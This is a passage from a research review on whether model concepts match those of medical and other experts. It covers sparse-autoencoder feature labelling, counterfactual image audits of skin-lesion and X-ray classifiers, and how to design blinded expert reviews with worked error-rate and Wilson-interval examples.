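The pipeline worked poorly on MAIRA-2, a specialist model that writes reports on chest X-rays. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Microsoft researchers Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the model. GPT-4o wrote the feature labels, and the researchers calculated each label's F1 score.

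Only 288 features (1.8%) scored above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. The best labels described specific things, such as the placement or removal of chest tubes (0.96) and the use of "however" in clinical findings (0.93). The worst were often generic. Seventeen features shared the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", with an F1 of 0.50.

Recall was consistently higher than precision, which suggests that the labels tended to be too general. The researchers treat 0.5 as chance level, but marking every example as a match would score 0.67 on their balanced test sets. Some features that scored between 0.5 and 0.75 may therefore have hardly informative labels.

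A feature with a low score may still be meaningful to a radiologist. The researchers gave GPT-4o only the text that accompanied each scan, because they doubted its ability to read X-rays. If a feature responded to something visible in the image but absent from the text, GPT-4o could not have labelled it correctly.

Medical experts did much better with selected features in a study of medical search. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the numerical codes that a search system uses to match questions with passages. A small medical language model wrote the labels and then predicted activations from them. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the real activations on the collection used for training, and 0.23 to 0.33 on five others.

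Five medical experts then used the labels to predict whether 30 features would respond to 30 passages. Their averaged predictions had an AUROC of 0.92 and were right for 27 passages. However, the researchers drew the 30 features from the 60 with the highest scores, and the SAE in their main analysis had 3,072 features. The result shows that experts can use the best labels, but it doesn't show how good the typical label is. Even for the best labels, 27 correct out of 30 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 73% to 98%.

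The experts were also predicting how the features would behave, not judging whether the features matched their own concepts. One search shows how these can differ. The question was which laboratory tests newborns taking retinoids need, and how often. The passage with the answer recommended blood fat and liver tests every three months, but it did not contain the words "laboratory" or "monitoring". The features labelled "laboratory" and "surveillance" did not respond to it, and it ranked 23rd. A clinician would recognise those tests as laboratory monitoring, so the two features seem to represent something narrower than their labels suggest.

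Specialists can also supply the names directly. Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, took an SAE trained on prostate biopsies and trained it further on tissue images in which pathologists had outlined growth patterns. This linked 69 of its 2,048 features to six named patterns. Without more training, the features for cribriform glands, one of the six patterns, detected them in biopsies from another hospital with an AUROC of 0.849. When the researchers removed the named features for a cancer grade, the system's predictions of that grade fell by 49% to 98%.

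These names are better grounded than a language model's guesses, but the method is less suited to finding where the model's concepts differ from human ones, because the extra training changed the features to fit the pathologists' outlines. The features no longer show how the original model divided the tissue.

### Wrong labels and incoherent features

A detection score can be low because the label is wrong, even though the feature responds to something coherent, or because the feature responds to a jumble of texts that no label could describe. A better label solves only the first problem. For the second, researchers would have to retrain the SAE or discard the feature.

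Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that helps people tell the two apart. They worked with 16,384 SAE features from the open model Gemma 2 9B. Three language models labelled each feature, and the tool displayed the labels, three scores for each label, and a sample of activating texts. Users sorted the features into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | What needs fixing |
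|---|---|---|
| Well explained | The labels fit the activating texts | Nothing |
| Missed syntax | The labels omit a shared surface pattern, such as part of a word | The label |
| Missed context | The labels omit a shared topic, field or tone | The label |
| Noisy activation | The activating texts have no coherent pattern | The SAE |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | The SAE |

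No one can spot the last category by looking at features one at a time. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. Both labels were accurate, and a user noticed the odd boundary only by comparing the two features.

Three interpretability researchers each spent about two hours with the tool. They assigned final categories to 88, 85 and 106 features by hand, and a classifier trained on their decisions categorised the rest. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set using macro-F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the five categories. They also tested a simple rule that assigned categories from the automated measurements alone.

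The rule scored 0.36, and the individual experts scored 0.40, 0.37 and 0.41, so human review seems to have added very little. But the totals hide opposite errors:

| Share of each category found | Rule using scores alone | Individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| Incoherent splitting | 77% | 23–44% |
| Well explained | 84% | 55–75% |
| Noisy activation | 10% | 67–87% |

The rule classified 58% of the noisy features as well explained. Anyone who used it to select features for further study would have kept many with no coherent meaning. This may be partly because the rule was lenient. A feature could pass with an average score of 0.35, although Kim and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance level. A stricter rule would probably have let through fewer noisy features, but it would also have rejected more good ones.

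The experts' totals are low mainly because of the classifier. The categories they assigned by hand scored 0.60, 0.65 and 0.63, while those the classifier assigned scored 0.29, 0.23 and 0.25. In all three experts' final results, between 43% and 47% of the features are labeled noisy, but these figures come almost entirely from the classifier's decisions.

When the researchers combined the three experts' work, the score rose to 0.62. Majority voting produced a net gain of 9 correct categories, far less than the gain of 158 from replacing the classifier's decisions with ones that another expert had made by hand. The reference set contains only features that at least one expert had categorised by hand, so for the group it included none of the classifier's decisions. The 0.62 therefore does not measure how well the group categorised the other 16,151 features, for which it relied on the classifier.

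The reference set is also a weak standard. One of the tool's developers and a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, separately categorised its 233 features. The developer then chose the final answers after consulting the model's reasons. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the set reflects one person's reading of the categories and is not independent ground truth. Only 27 of the features belong to the two "missed" categories, yet those categories determine 40% of the macro-F1.

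The experts disagreed mostly about how strict to be when choosing between "well explained" and "noisy" (Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66). The estimate that automation passed 58% of noisy features depends on where the developer drew that line. The gap between 10% and at least 67% is large enough that the rule was probably missing many noisy features, but a different judge could change the exact figures.

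### Reading the label first

Two of the experts looked at the activating texts and formed their own idea of each feature before reading the labels. The third read a summary of the labels first. For one feature, the summary was the word "missing". This expert looked for that idea in the texts, found few matches and decided that the label needed revision, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted" and changed the verdict to "well explained". The same expert reversed two other verdicts in this way. The other two experts showed no such pattern.

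Kim and colleagues attribute the reversals to anchoring, meaning that the label influenced what the expert saw in the texts. This is plausible, but the evidence is three decisions by one person. "Citation omitted" does express that something is missing, so the label may have helped the expert find a real pattern. Still, reading the texts before the labels takes little extra effort and may help reviewers notice patterns that the labels leave out.

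The reader's expertise also matters. The experts in this study specialised in interpretability. That was enough for features about "state" or missing citations, but they, like lay raters, could miss a pattern that a radiologist would recognise. If developers discard every low-scoring feature before specialists see them, they may lose features that match an expert's concept but that the labelling model couldn't describe.

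## What have medical specialists found by reviewing counterfactual images?

Medical specialists who reviewed counterfactual images found that classifiers rely on many of the signs doctors use, but also on details such as a photograph's colour balance, the hair around a mole or a patient's eyeliner. Reviewers compare two versions of an image that the classifier labels differently and describe how they differ, so they don't have to interpret the network's internal features. It is harder to tell whether a difference comes from the classifier or from the program that generated the images.

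### Training a generator to flip the verdict

Let f(x) be a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for how likely image x is to show a melanoma. Researchers train a second network, the generator G, which takes an image x and a target score c and returns an altered image G(x, c). The classifier itself stays fixed. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, trained their generators to minimise a sum of three penalties:

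L = λ₁ L_verdict + λ₂ L_same + λ₃ L_real

L_verdict is large when the classifier's score for the altered image is far from the target. For a target of 0.85, L_verdict is about 0.65 if the classifier gives 0.30 and about 0.01 if it gives 0.80.

L_same keeps the altered image close to the original:

L_same = ‖x − G(x, f(x))‖₁ + ‖x − G(G(x, c), f(x))‖₁

The first part of the penalty compares the image x with the generator's output when the target is the score x already has. The second part compares x with the result of altering it and then altering it back. Both results should match x. Without this penalty, the generator could replace one patient's mole with another's.

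L_real comes from a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The penalty is large when the discriminator succeeds.

The weights affect what reviewers see. DeGrave and colleagues started with a weight of λ₂ = 100, taken from an earlier publication, and lowered it to 3, at which point they could see the differences between the images. The changes may therefore be larger than those needed to flip the classifier's prediction.

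They also fixed a flaw in the earlier method, whose discriminator compared generated "malignant" images only with real images that the classifier scored as malignant. As a result, the generator tended to add anything common in those real images, even if it did not affect the classifier's score. To show this, the researchers trained a classifier on ordinary images, then added a red dot to every melanoma image used to train the generator. When the old method altered an image to change the classifier's prediction, it also altered the dot, so a reviewer might have concluded that the classifier relies on red dots. The new method compares generated images with real images of every kind, and it did not alter the dot.

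### Differences that a heat map can't show

Heat maps, the usual way to explain an image classifier, mark the parts of an image that most affect the classification, but they don't show which features of those parts matter. If a heat map highlights a mole, the classifier might be responding to the mole's colour, border or pattern of pigment. If the classifier responds to the tint of the whole photograph, there is no particular place to highlight.

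DeGrave and colleagues tried three popular heat-map methods on one of their classifiers. They learned only that the classifier might focus on the lesion, and even this finding varied by method. Counterfactual versions of the same images showed that darker pigment, more colours, redness and a blue-white veil (a hazy patch associated with melanoma) raised the classifier's score.

### Five skin-lesion classifiers

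The researchers studied five classifiers, all of them old by the standards of late 2026:

| Classifier | Origin | Intended images |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic classifier from 2017 | Both kinds |
| ModelDerm | Academic classifier from 2018 | Clinical photographs |
| Scanoma | Phone app available in 2023 | Clinical photographs |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Phone app available in 2023 | Clinical photographs |
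| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller, retrained version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic images |

Clinical photographs come from ordinary cameras, while dermoscopic images come from a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The researchers trained ten generators, one for each combination of classifier and image type.

For each original image and each of five classifiers, a generator made one version that the classifier scored as benign and one that it scored as malignant. Reviewers compared these two versions, so any mark the generator left on all its pictures would appear in both. The researchers kept an original only if all its generated versions were classified as intended and neither dermatologist saw obvious artefacts in them. This left 100 dermoscopic images and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs.

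Two dermatologists then reviewed the pairs independently. Both were co-authors of the study, but they worked blind, with pairs from different classifiers shuffled together and the "malignant" picture on either side. They first said which picture looked more like a melanoma, then listed the differences. For the first 100 pairs, each dermatologist used their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list of options for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still add new ones. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so reviewing all 960 would take one person about 24 hours.

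### What the dermatologists found

For every classifier and both kinds of image, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was. Darker lesions usually received higher melanoma scores, which agrees with how dermatologists read them. Three classifiers (DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD) also responded to atypical pigment networks, which are irregular meshes of pigment that dermatologists look for in dermoscopic images. More colours in a lesion usually raised the score too.

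The classifiers also responded to the skin around the lesion. In dermoscopic images, a pinker background made DeepDerm's prediction more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of SIIM-ISIC's dermoscopic pairs, the highest share for any of the five classifiers. Hair was usually associated with benign predictions in dermoscopic images but sometimes with malignant ones in clinical photographs. More prominent skin grooves were associated with benign predictions from Scanoma and ModelDerm.

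DeGrave and colleagues found no dermatological literature showing that dermatologists commonly use these background signs. Some might still be informative, since hair and skin grooves can indicate where on the body a lesion is. Colour balance is harder to defend because it can depend on the camera and lighting.

In clinical photographs, darker background skin was consistently associated with malignant predictions. The effect was strongest for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, whose training images showed only light skin. The reviewers couldn't tell whether the pictures showed darker skin or dimmer lighting, because a generator may change both together. A classifier that responds to either could be less reliable for patients with dark skin.

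The first question, about which picture looked more like a melanoma, directly measures agreement between the dermatologists and the classifier. Cohen's kappa is informative here because each pair includes a picture that the classifier rejects. Kappa was generally positive, but it was negative for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images, where the dermatologists chose the picture that ModelDerm called benign more than half the time.

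ModelDerm tended to rate darker dermoscopic lesions as more benign, while the dermatologists did the opposite. It misclassified one melanoma as benign, and the counterfactual image that changed this classification had lighter pigment, more redness and less hair. ModelDerm's developers had trained it only on clinical photographs, so dermoscopic images were outside its intended use. But its agreement with the dermatologists was also poor on clinical photographs.

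Scanoma agreed most with the dermatologists on both kinds of image, although other classifiers were better at detecting melanoma.

The counts don't measure how much each sign matters to a classifier. Reviewers might miss a subtle change that strongly affects the score, or notice an obvious one that has little effect. The screening may also have removed real mismatches, because a classifier could rely on a pattern that dermatologists would dismiss as an artefact. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that human biases could hide patterns peculiar to the classifiers.

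### Confirming a finding by changing the image directly

The two images in a counterfactual pair often differ in several ways at once. Suppose the malignant version has a darker lesion, pinker skin and less hair, and the classifier's score rises from 0.3 to 0.7. A reviewer can't tell from the pair how much each change contributed to the rise, if at all.

Researchers can test the effect of a particular difference by changing only that attribute in real images. DeGrave and colleagues did this for colour, shifting the tint of all 20,260 dermoscopic images in their collection with a standard formula instead of a generator. As the review had implied, pinker images received more benign scores from DeepDerm and more malignant ones from Scanoma. The largest average change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, which could easily change the verdict in a borderline case.

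This is good evidence that colour balance affects the classifiers, and it supports the researchers' view that the "pinker skin" in the generated pictures was a change in the tint of the whole image. It doesn't isolate the effect of the background skin, because the formula also recoloured the lesion.

The researchers did not confirm the other findings this way, because existing techniques could not reliably change most of the other signs one at a time. Adding an atypical pigment network, for example, would probably alter the lesion's darkness too. Some signs could be tested without image editing. A clinic could test the effect of hair by photographing the same mole before and after shaving the skin around it.

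Retraining a generator produced the same kinds of differences between benign and malignant images, so chance variation in training is unlikely to explain them. However, every retrained generator could share the same bias.

### Radiology residents and enlarged hearts

In *Explaining the black-box smoothly*, Singla, Eslami and colleagues (2023) instead asked whether counterfactual images help doctors understand a classifier. Their generator altered chest X-rays using a similar set of penalties, plus one designed to preserve anatomy and objects such as pacemakers. This addition only partly worked, as an automatic detector found the pacemaker in just 52% of the altered images.

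Twelve radiology residents (qualified doctors training as specialists) each looked at six X-rays and the classifier's verdict on whether the heart was enlarged. They saw the verdict alone, with a heat map, with a video from an older image-translation method called CycleGAN, and with a video from the new method. For each version, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that they understood the verdict. The average rating was 3.14 for the verdict alone, 3.31 with the heat map, 3.24 with the CycleGAN video and 3.72 with the new method's video.

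Only the difference between the new method and no explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.018). That result is less certain than it looks because the calculation treated the ratings as independent, although each resident gave several.

The residents' comments explain why the heat maps helped so little. Doctors diagnose an enlarged heart by comparing its width with the width of the chest, but the heat maps highlighted parts of the heart and missed its border. In the new videos, residents could see the border move. Singla and colleagues also measured the ratio of heart width to chest width automatically, and it changed in the expected direction when the model's classification changed. This measurement is better evidence of a shared concept than the ratings, because it doesn't depend on whether anyone felt they understood.

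People can feel they understand a classifier when they have only assumed it works the way they do. When the residents saw no explanation, in 23 of the 72 comments they either said they understood the verdict because it was correct or assumed the system measured the heart as a radiologist would. A reviewer who starts with that assumption could easily overlook a mismatch between the model's concepts and human ones.

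In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists rated their confidence in 240 positive model predictions, half of them wrong. Compared with heat maps and similar methods, counterfactual images increased the radiologists' confidence in the correct predictions but had no significant effect on their confidence in the wrong ones.

### A panel from several disciplines

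In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) tried to show reviewers one change at a time. Their generator, StylEx, has many internal controls that each affect some aspect of the picture. The researchers adjusted each control separately and selected those that most changed the classifier's score. They then showed the effects to a panel of machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist in the relevant kind of image.

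Researchers applied the method to eight prediction tasks using chest X-rays and photographs of the outer eye and retina. Some of the changes in the images were signs that doctors already knew. The cataract classifier responded to spokes in the lens and a dimmer red reflection from the eye, and the classifier for abnormal chest X-rays responded to an enlarged left side of the heart.

Other features had more to do with patients' habits or how hospitals take images. Thicker eyeliner raised the predicted probability of low haemoglobin. The panel suspected that make-up was a proxy for sex and age, because low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age and the same eyeliner change also affected the classifier's prediction of the patient's sex. The exposure of a chest X-ray affected whether the classifier labelled it abnormal. The panel suggested this was because hospitals often use portable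 machines, whose exposure varies more, for sicker patients.

A specialist in eyes or lungs could describe these changes but might not think of the social or technical explanation, which is a good reason to include other disciplines. But the explanations are only hypotheses, and a panel can plausibly explain almost any result. In one task, a classifier predicted patients' race from chest X-rays, and a higher collarbone lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. The panel attributed this to portable X-rays, in which the collarbone tends to sit higher. However, Black patients have higher hospitalisation rates, so the panel would have expected the opposite effect. It then suggested that the training data contained an unusual mix of patients. Checking the collarbone effect separately in portable and standard X-rays would test the explanation.

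Lang and colleagues also found that the experts could see some changes in an animation but couldn't describe them clearly or explain why they should matter. Such a change might be a new medical sign, a fault in the data or a side effect of the generator, and looking at more pictures of the same kind won't necessarily show which it is.

### Explaining one opaque model with another

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that these methods use one black box to explain another. When a generated image changes the classifier's decision, some of its differences from the original may reflect what the generator learned about medical images rather than what the classifier uses.

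The earlier studies offer some support for this. The generator in the red-dot experiment altered a mark that the classifier had no reason to use. In the study by Singla and colleagues, 17 comments on the new videos described changes in density, contrast or other attributes unrelated to an enlarged heart. The researchers thought these changes might be a sign that the classifier relied on shortcuts. But the CycleGAN videos received the same number of such comments, and CycleGAN had learned to alter images without using the classifier, so the changes in both sets of videos may have come from the generators or their training images.

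The remedy that Kelly and colleagues propose does without a generator:

1. Take an image that the classifier calls healthy, and find the most similar image that it calls diseased.
2. Find a minimal set of pixels in the diseased image that is enough, with everything else masked, for the classifier to call it diseased.
3. Choose a small patch of the healthy image and move its pixel values step by step towards those in that set.
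4. Stop when the verdict flips. If it never does, try a larger patch.

The researchers tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images. It changed the classification of 85% of the brain scans and 67% of the skin images while staying within set limits on two measures of visual change. One of these limits was looser for the skin images. Under tight limits, the method did better than the two generators it was compared with, but the generators succeeded more often on the skin images when larger changes were allowed. The generators were also at a disadvantage because the training sets were small, with brain scans from only 110 patients.

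This method makes it easier to trace where each change came from, but it still depends on the choice of reference images, similarity measure and patch shape. It is also poorly suited to some of the most important dermatology findings. For example, a small patch can't show that a classifier responds to the tint of the whole photograph.

The altered patch doesn't have to look like disease. Kelly and colleagues consider this an advantage, because if a meaningless smudge changes the classifier's answer from "healthy" to "tumour", the classifier has a fault. A radiologist may reasonably object that no scanner would produce that smudge. Kelly and colleagues have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful. *MiMICRI*, which makes counterfactual heart images by replacing anatomical structures, provides some evidence. Experts found that its images helped them reason about predictions,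 but had doubts about how plausible the images were and whether the approach would work for other kinds of scan.

### Testing the method on classifiers with known answers

Another response to the objection is to keep the generator and test whether its counterfactuals reveal what a classifier has learned when researchers already know the answer. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deliberately linked a diagnosis to the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at ten levels of strength. Comparing each X-ray with a counterfactual generated as if taken from the other direction revealed that the classifier was using this link as a shortcut, which ordinary accuracy figures had not shown.

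In a more detailed test, *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) built a generator with seven controls, one for each sign on a checklist that dermatologists use for melanoma. They also trained classifiers to detect a single sign, and checked whether that sign's control affected the classifier's score most.

Their first attempt failed because a classifier meant to detect the blue-white veil responded much more strongly to the controls for blood vessels and pigmentation. Almost none of the training images showed a veil, so the "high veil" and "low veil" groups differed far more in blood vessels than in veils, and the classifier had apparently learned that difference. When the researchers matched the groups on the other six signs, the method identified the right sign for all 16 new classifiers, which covered four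 signs, and for all 12 classifiers trained on three of those signs with labels from a second network.

The controls also changed features they were not meant to change. Moving the pigmentation control changed a separate network's measure of veil by 7.2 standard deviations, but its measure of pigmentation by only 3.2. If a reviewer were told that the classifier "responds to pigmentation", that description would actually cover its response to several features changing together.

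Rahman and colleagues also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, so the classifiers could not learn anything real about melanoma. The original test would still have accepted four of them as pigmentation detectors. A generator can therefore produce an apparently clear finding even for a classifier with no meaningful concept.

The pigmentation control nevertheless raised the melanoma score of all 21 genuine melanoma classifiers trained on two large image collections. The average effect, adjusted for differences in score range, was about four times as large as in the shuffled classifiers. This agrees with what the two dermatologists found in 2023 with a different generator and different classifiers. However, no dermatologist reviewed the new pictures, so a specialist might not call the changes atypical pigmentation.

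### Specialists and newer generators

Many newer studies use diffusion models, which generally produce more realistic images than older generators, but researchers don't always ask specialists to check the images. *RoentMod* (2025) criticises one earlier X-ray editor because its developers judged its images by changes in a classifier's predictions, which may not match a radiologist's reading.

Realism is relatively easy for specialists to check. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification*, Garcia, Mourão and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to replace marked lesions in mammograms with healthy-looking tissue. A radiologist with over 35 years of experience rated 70 edited and 30 real mammograms without knowing which were which. Both kinds often scored only 2 or 3 out of 5 for realism, and the edited ones scored slightly lower. The radiologist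 also criticised the quality of the original collection. Without the real images for comparison, the researchers might have blamed the generator for all the low scores. Six other radiologists rated 100 edited images and tended to give lower scores when the model had replaced a larger area.

No classifier guided these edits, so even perfect scores would show only that the model can generate images of healthy breast tissue, not what a cancer classifier has learned.

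Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, had specialists check both realism and content. Their system describes a small piece of a tissue slide with 512 numbers, z, and moves them in the direction d that raises the classifier's score for another diagnosis:

ẑ = z + α · 512 · d

The number α sets the step size, and a diffusion model turns the new numbers back into an image. Pathologists watched the original tissue image change into the altered version and recorded which features appeared or disappeared. In a separate blind test, experts judged whether images were real or synthetic.

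The researchers also separated changes in staining from changes in tissue structure, because laboratories stain slides differently and a classifier might learn those differences instead of the disease. For a classifier that predicts a genetic marker in colorectal cancer, it was mostly the changes in tissue structure that changed its predictions.

This design partly avoids the problem of explaining one model with another, because the classifier and the generator use the same 512 numbers. But it limits which classifiers the method can examine. A classifier that a hospital has bought would probably use different numbers, so it would not guide the pictures. The hospital could still check whether the pictures change that classifier's prediction, much as Žigutytė and colleagues used independent classifiers to confirm their results.

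## How should an expert review be designed?

Experts reject examples for many reasons besides a concept mismatch. The example may be badly written, the reviewer may be strict, or the case may be borderline. Researchers can separate these causes by having experts judge a mix of real and generated examples without telling them which are which.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a language model's concept of delirium, a sudden and fluctuating state of confusion, matches that of its geriatricians. It could run the review like this:

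1. The geriatricians write down what counts as delirium and list borderline cases.
2. Researchers have the model write 200 cases and keep all of them.
3. They add 50 real cases of delirium and 50 real near misses, such as patients with dementia but no delirium.
4. They put all 300 cases in the same format, remove any sign of their source and shuffle them.
5. At least two geriatricians judge every case separately, before seeing any label or model explanation.
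6. For each rejection, they give a reason and the smallest correction that would make the case acceptable.
7. The researchers compare how often the geriatricians rejected generated and real cases.

### Settling the concept first

People often work out what they mean by a concept only while judging examples. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) interviewed five professional content moderators and studied 20 definitions that moderators had written at work. The moderators usually listed what belonged and what didn't, then searched for borderline images. For "beautiful images", they contrasted city parks with factories, then had to reconsider when they found a former industrial site that was now a park.

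If experts change their definition of a concept halfway through a review, their early and late verdicts are about different concepts. A pilot of 20 or 30 cases that don't count towards the result would bring up many of the surprises that lead to such changes, so the experts can settle the definition before the review starts. If they still have to change it later, they should judge the earlier cases again.

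Two people can also mean different things by the same words. Wang and colleagues had nine people without moderation experience define "healthy food", in two groups that used different tools. Before anyone had refined a definition, the same classifier, using only the initial description, scored an average F1 of 0.48 against one group's labels and 0.82 against the other's, so the gap came from differences between the people. A reviewer from the stricter group would have rejected many examples that the other group accepted.

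Lengthening a definition may not make it more accurate. In *The Counterexample Game*, Drucker and Mahowald (2026) had language models take turns finding a counterexample to a definition and repairing the definition. Over 50 rounds, the definitions grew from 11 words to an average of 95, but their accuracy, as rated by Claude Opus 4.5, stopped improving after about two rounds. Experts might make better repairs, but a short definition with a list of cases they have judged is probably easier to apply than a paragraph of exceptions. For delirium, the list might include a patient with dementia who suddenly becomes more confused (accept) and a patient who was confused for ten minutes after an anaesthetic (experts disagree).

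Experts also agree more when the criteria are observable. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), three experts rated 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Their median agreement, measured with weighted kappa (which gives partial credit for close ratings), was 0.69 for whether the supporter encouraged the person to elaborate, but 0.43 for whether the supporter demonstrated understanding. Similarly, experts should agree more on "confusion that began within the past week" than on "seems acutely confused".

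### Choosing the examples

Researchers should choose the prompt, the settings and the number of cases before they see any output, and keep the dull cases, because striking examples alone can't show how often a model goes wrong. They can still ask the model for subtypes that the sample missed, as long as they report those results separately.

Random sampling works less well when reviewers judge existing inputs and the concept is rare, because the sample may contain hardly any instances of it. *Agile Modeling* (Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues, 2023) dealt with this problem in tests of image classifiers by dividing the images into ten bands by classifier score and taking 20 from each.

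This gives reviewers enough of both kinds of image, but it distorts the overall error rate. Suppose 9,000 images have low scores and 1,000 have high scores. Reviewers check 100 from each group and disagree with the classifier on 2 of the low-scoring images and 30 of the high-scoring ones. That is 16% of the images they checked, but weighting each group by its size gives an estimate of 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8% for the whole collection. Stretcu and colleagues chose not to reweight their results, because a mistake in the largest band would have outweighed everything else. Their scores are therefore better for comparing classifiers than for estimating how often one is wrong.

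Including real examples in the review provides a baseline, since experts reject some of those too. In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), ten creative-writing experts judged 48 short stories on 14 yes-or-no questions. Twelve stories came from the *New Yorker*, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 (all long obsolete) wrote the other 36. The *New Yorker* stories passed 85% of the time on average, but only 61% of the time on character development. GPT-4's pass rate of 17% on that question is poor, but it should be compared with 61% rather than 100%.

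The human-written and model-generated examples should differ only in what the review is about. Chakrabarty and colleagues had the models write from one-sentence summaries of the *New Yorker* plots. The models' first drafts were too short, so the researchers had them expand each story until it was within 200 words of the original. Otherwise, the experts might have been judging plot or length. In the delirium review, abbreviations would make real hospital notes easy to recognise, so someone would have to rewrite the notes in the style of the generated cases without changing the clinical facts.

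The choice of real examples also limits the conclusions a review can support. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the models with acclaimed authors and included no amateur stories, so their results don't show how the models compare with ordinary writers. The hospital should therefore take its real cases from ordinary wards. If it took them from a textbook, the generated cases might differ from them only in being less typical.

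Near misses test whether the reviewers are paying attention. A reviewer who accepted everything would approve all 200 generated cases and all 50 real ones, which would look like a perfect match between the two concepts. If the geriatricians reject 45 of the 50 near misses, they catch about 90% of such cases. The hospital needs to get the right answers for the near misses from another source, such as the diagnosis after months of follow-up.

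### Hiding which examples are generated

Chakrabarty and colleagues shuffled the stories, removed the authors' names and didn't tell the experts how many were written by humans. They also told the experts not to use search engines and checked that they hadn't read the stories before.

Even so, when the experts guessed each story's origin at the end, they attributed more than 80% of the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stories to AI. One had noticed that words such as "tendrils" kept recurring. The researchers believe the experts recognised the stories by their literary faults, but some of the low marks may reflect prejudice against AI writing.

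Asking for the guess last was a good decision, because asking earlier would have drawn attention to the source. The guesses can also help test for prejudice against AI writing. The hospital could look only at the generated cases that the geriatricians took for real. If the geriatricians still rejected those more often than the real cases, prejudice would be an unlikely explanation.

Reviewers can't favour real examples if they see only generated ones, as the two dermatologists did when they compared pairs of images. But this design has no baseline of real examples.

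### Taking the verdict first, then the reason

A label or explanation can influence what a reviewer notices, as seems to have happened with an expert in the DECODE study. The tool built by Wang and colleagues shows the classifier's prediction and reasoning before the person labels the image. This makes sense for helping someone build a classifier quickly, but in a review it would make agreement hard to interpret, because seeing the model's answer might have changed the reviewer's.

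Reviewers can still see the model's explanation later. The software can lock the first verdict, show the explanation and record any change separately.

Chakrabarty and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no verdict and a written reason of at least one to three sentences. The verdicts are easy to count, and the reasons help researchers interpret them. In Drucker and Mahowald's study, one definition of accusing was "to say someone did something wrong", and the proposed counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three of five raters accepted the counterexample. Another thought the remark was an accusation, as the definition implied. The fifth thought the definition was ambiguous, a problem researchers would have missed if they had only counted verdicts.

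People can also agree for different reasons. In one conversation that Kumar and colleagues describe, the experts and a crowd worker thought a reply showed some understanding of a lonely person. The experts pointed to the sentence "Being alone is difficult", while the crowd worker pointed to the supporter's remark about reconnecting with an old friend.

Reviewers should suggest a correction when they reject a case, so that researchers can test their reason. If a geriatrician writes only that the onset is "too slow", the researchers can't be sure what would have been fast enough. If the correction is "change four months to two days", they can make that change and give the new case to a different reviewer. If that reviewer accepts it but others keep rejecting the original, the speed of onset was probably the problem. Reviewers also need an option for cases too unclear to judge, so that researchers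 don't mistake poor writing for a difference in concepts.

### Using more than one reviewer

A review needs more than one expert, because experts disagree too much to rely on one person's verdicts. The writing experts' agreement on individual questions about the stories averaged 0.41 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two judges. They agreed more on how many of the 14 questions a story passed, with a correlation of 0.69.

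Suppose 20 of the 200 generated cases aren't really delirium. Each geriatrician rejects 80% of those but wrongly rejects 10% of the 180 good ones. One reviewer would then reject 16 bad cases and 18 good ones, so just over half of the rejections would be mistakes. If two reviewers err independently, they would both reject about 13 bad cases and only 2 good ones. They would disagree on about 39 others, which can go to a third reviewer. Experts with similar training tend to make similar mistakes, so the real benefit of a second reviewer would be smaller.

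Reviewers should finish judging the examples before they discuss any of them, or one may just repeat another's opinion. Researchers should keep the original verdicts, because an example the experts disagree on may be borderline.

### Working out the result

Suppose the geriatricians reject 24 of the 200 generated cases and 6 of the 50 real ones. Both rates are 12%, so there is no sign of a mismatch. If the geriatricians had rejected only 1 of the 50 real cases, the same 24 rejections would suggest that something was wrong with the generated ones.

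To see how much chance could affect these rates, the researchers can calculate a 95% interval for each. The Wilson interval works well for small samples:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96.

| Cases | Rejected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 24 of 200 | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% |
| Real, first scenario | 6 of 50 | 12% | 5.6% to 23.8% |
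| Real, second scenario | 1 of 50 | 2% | 0.4% to 10.5% |

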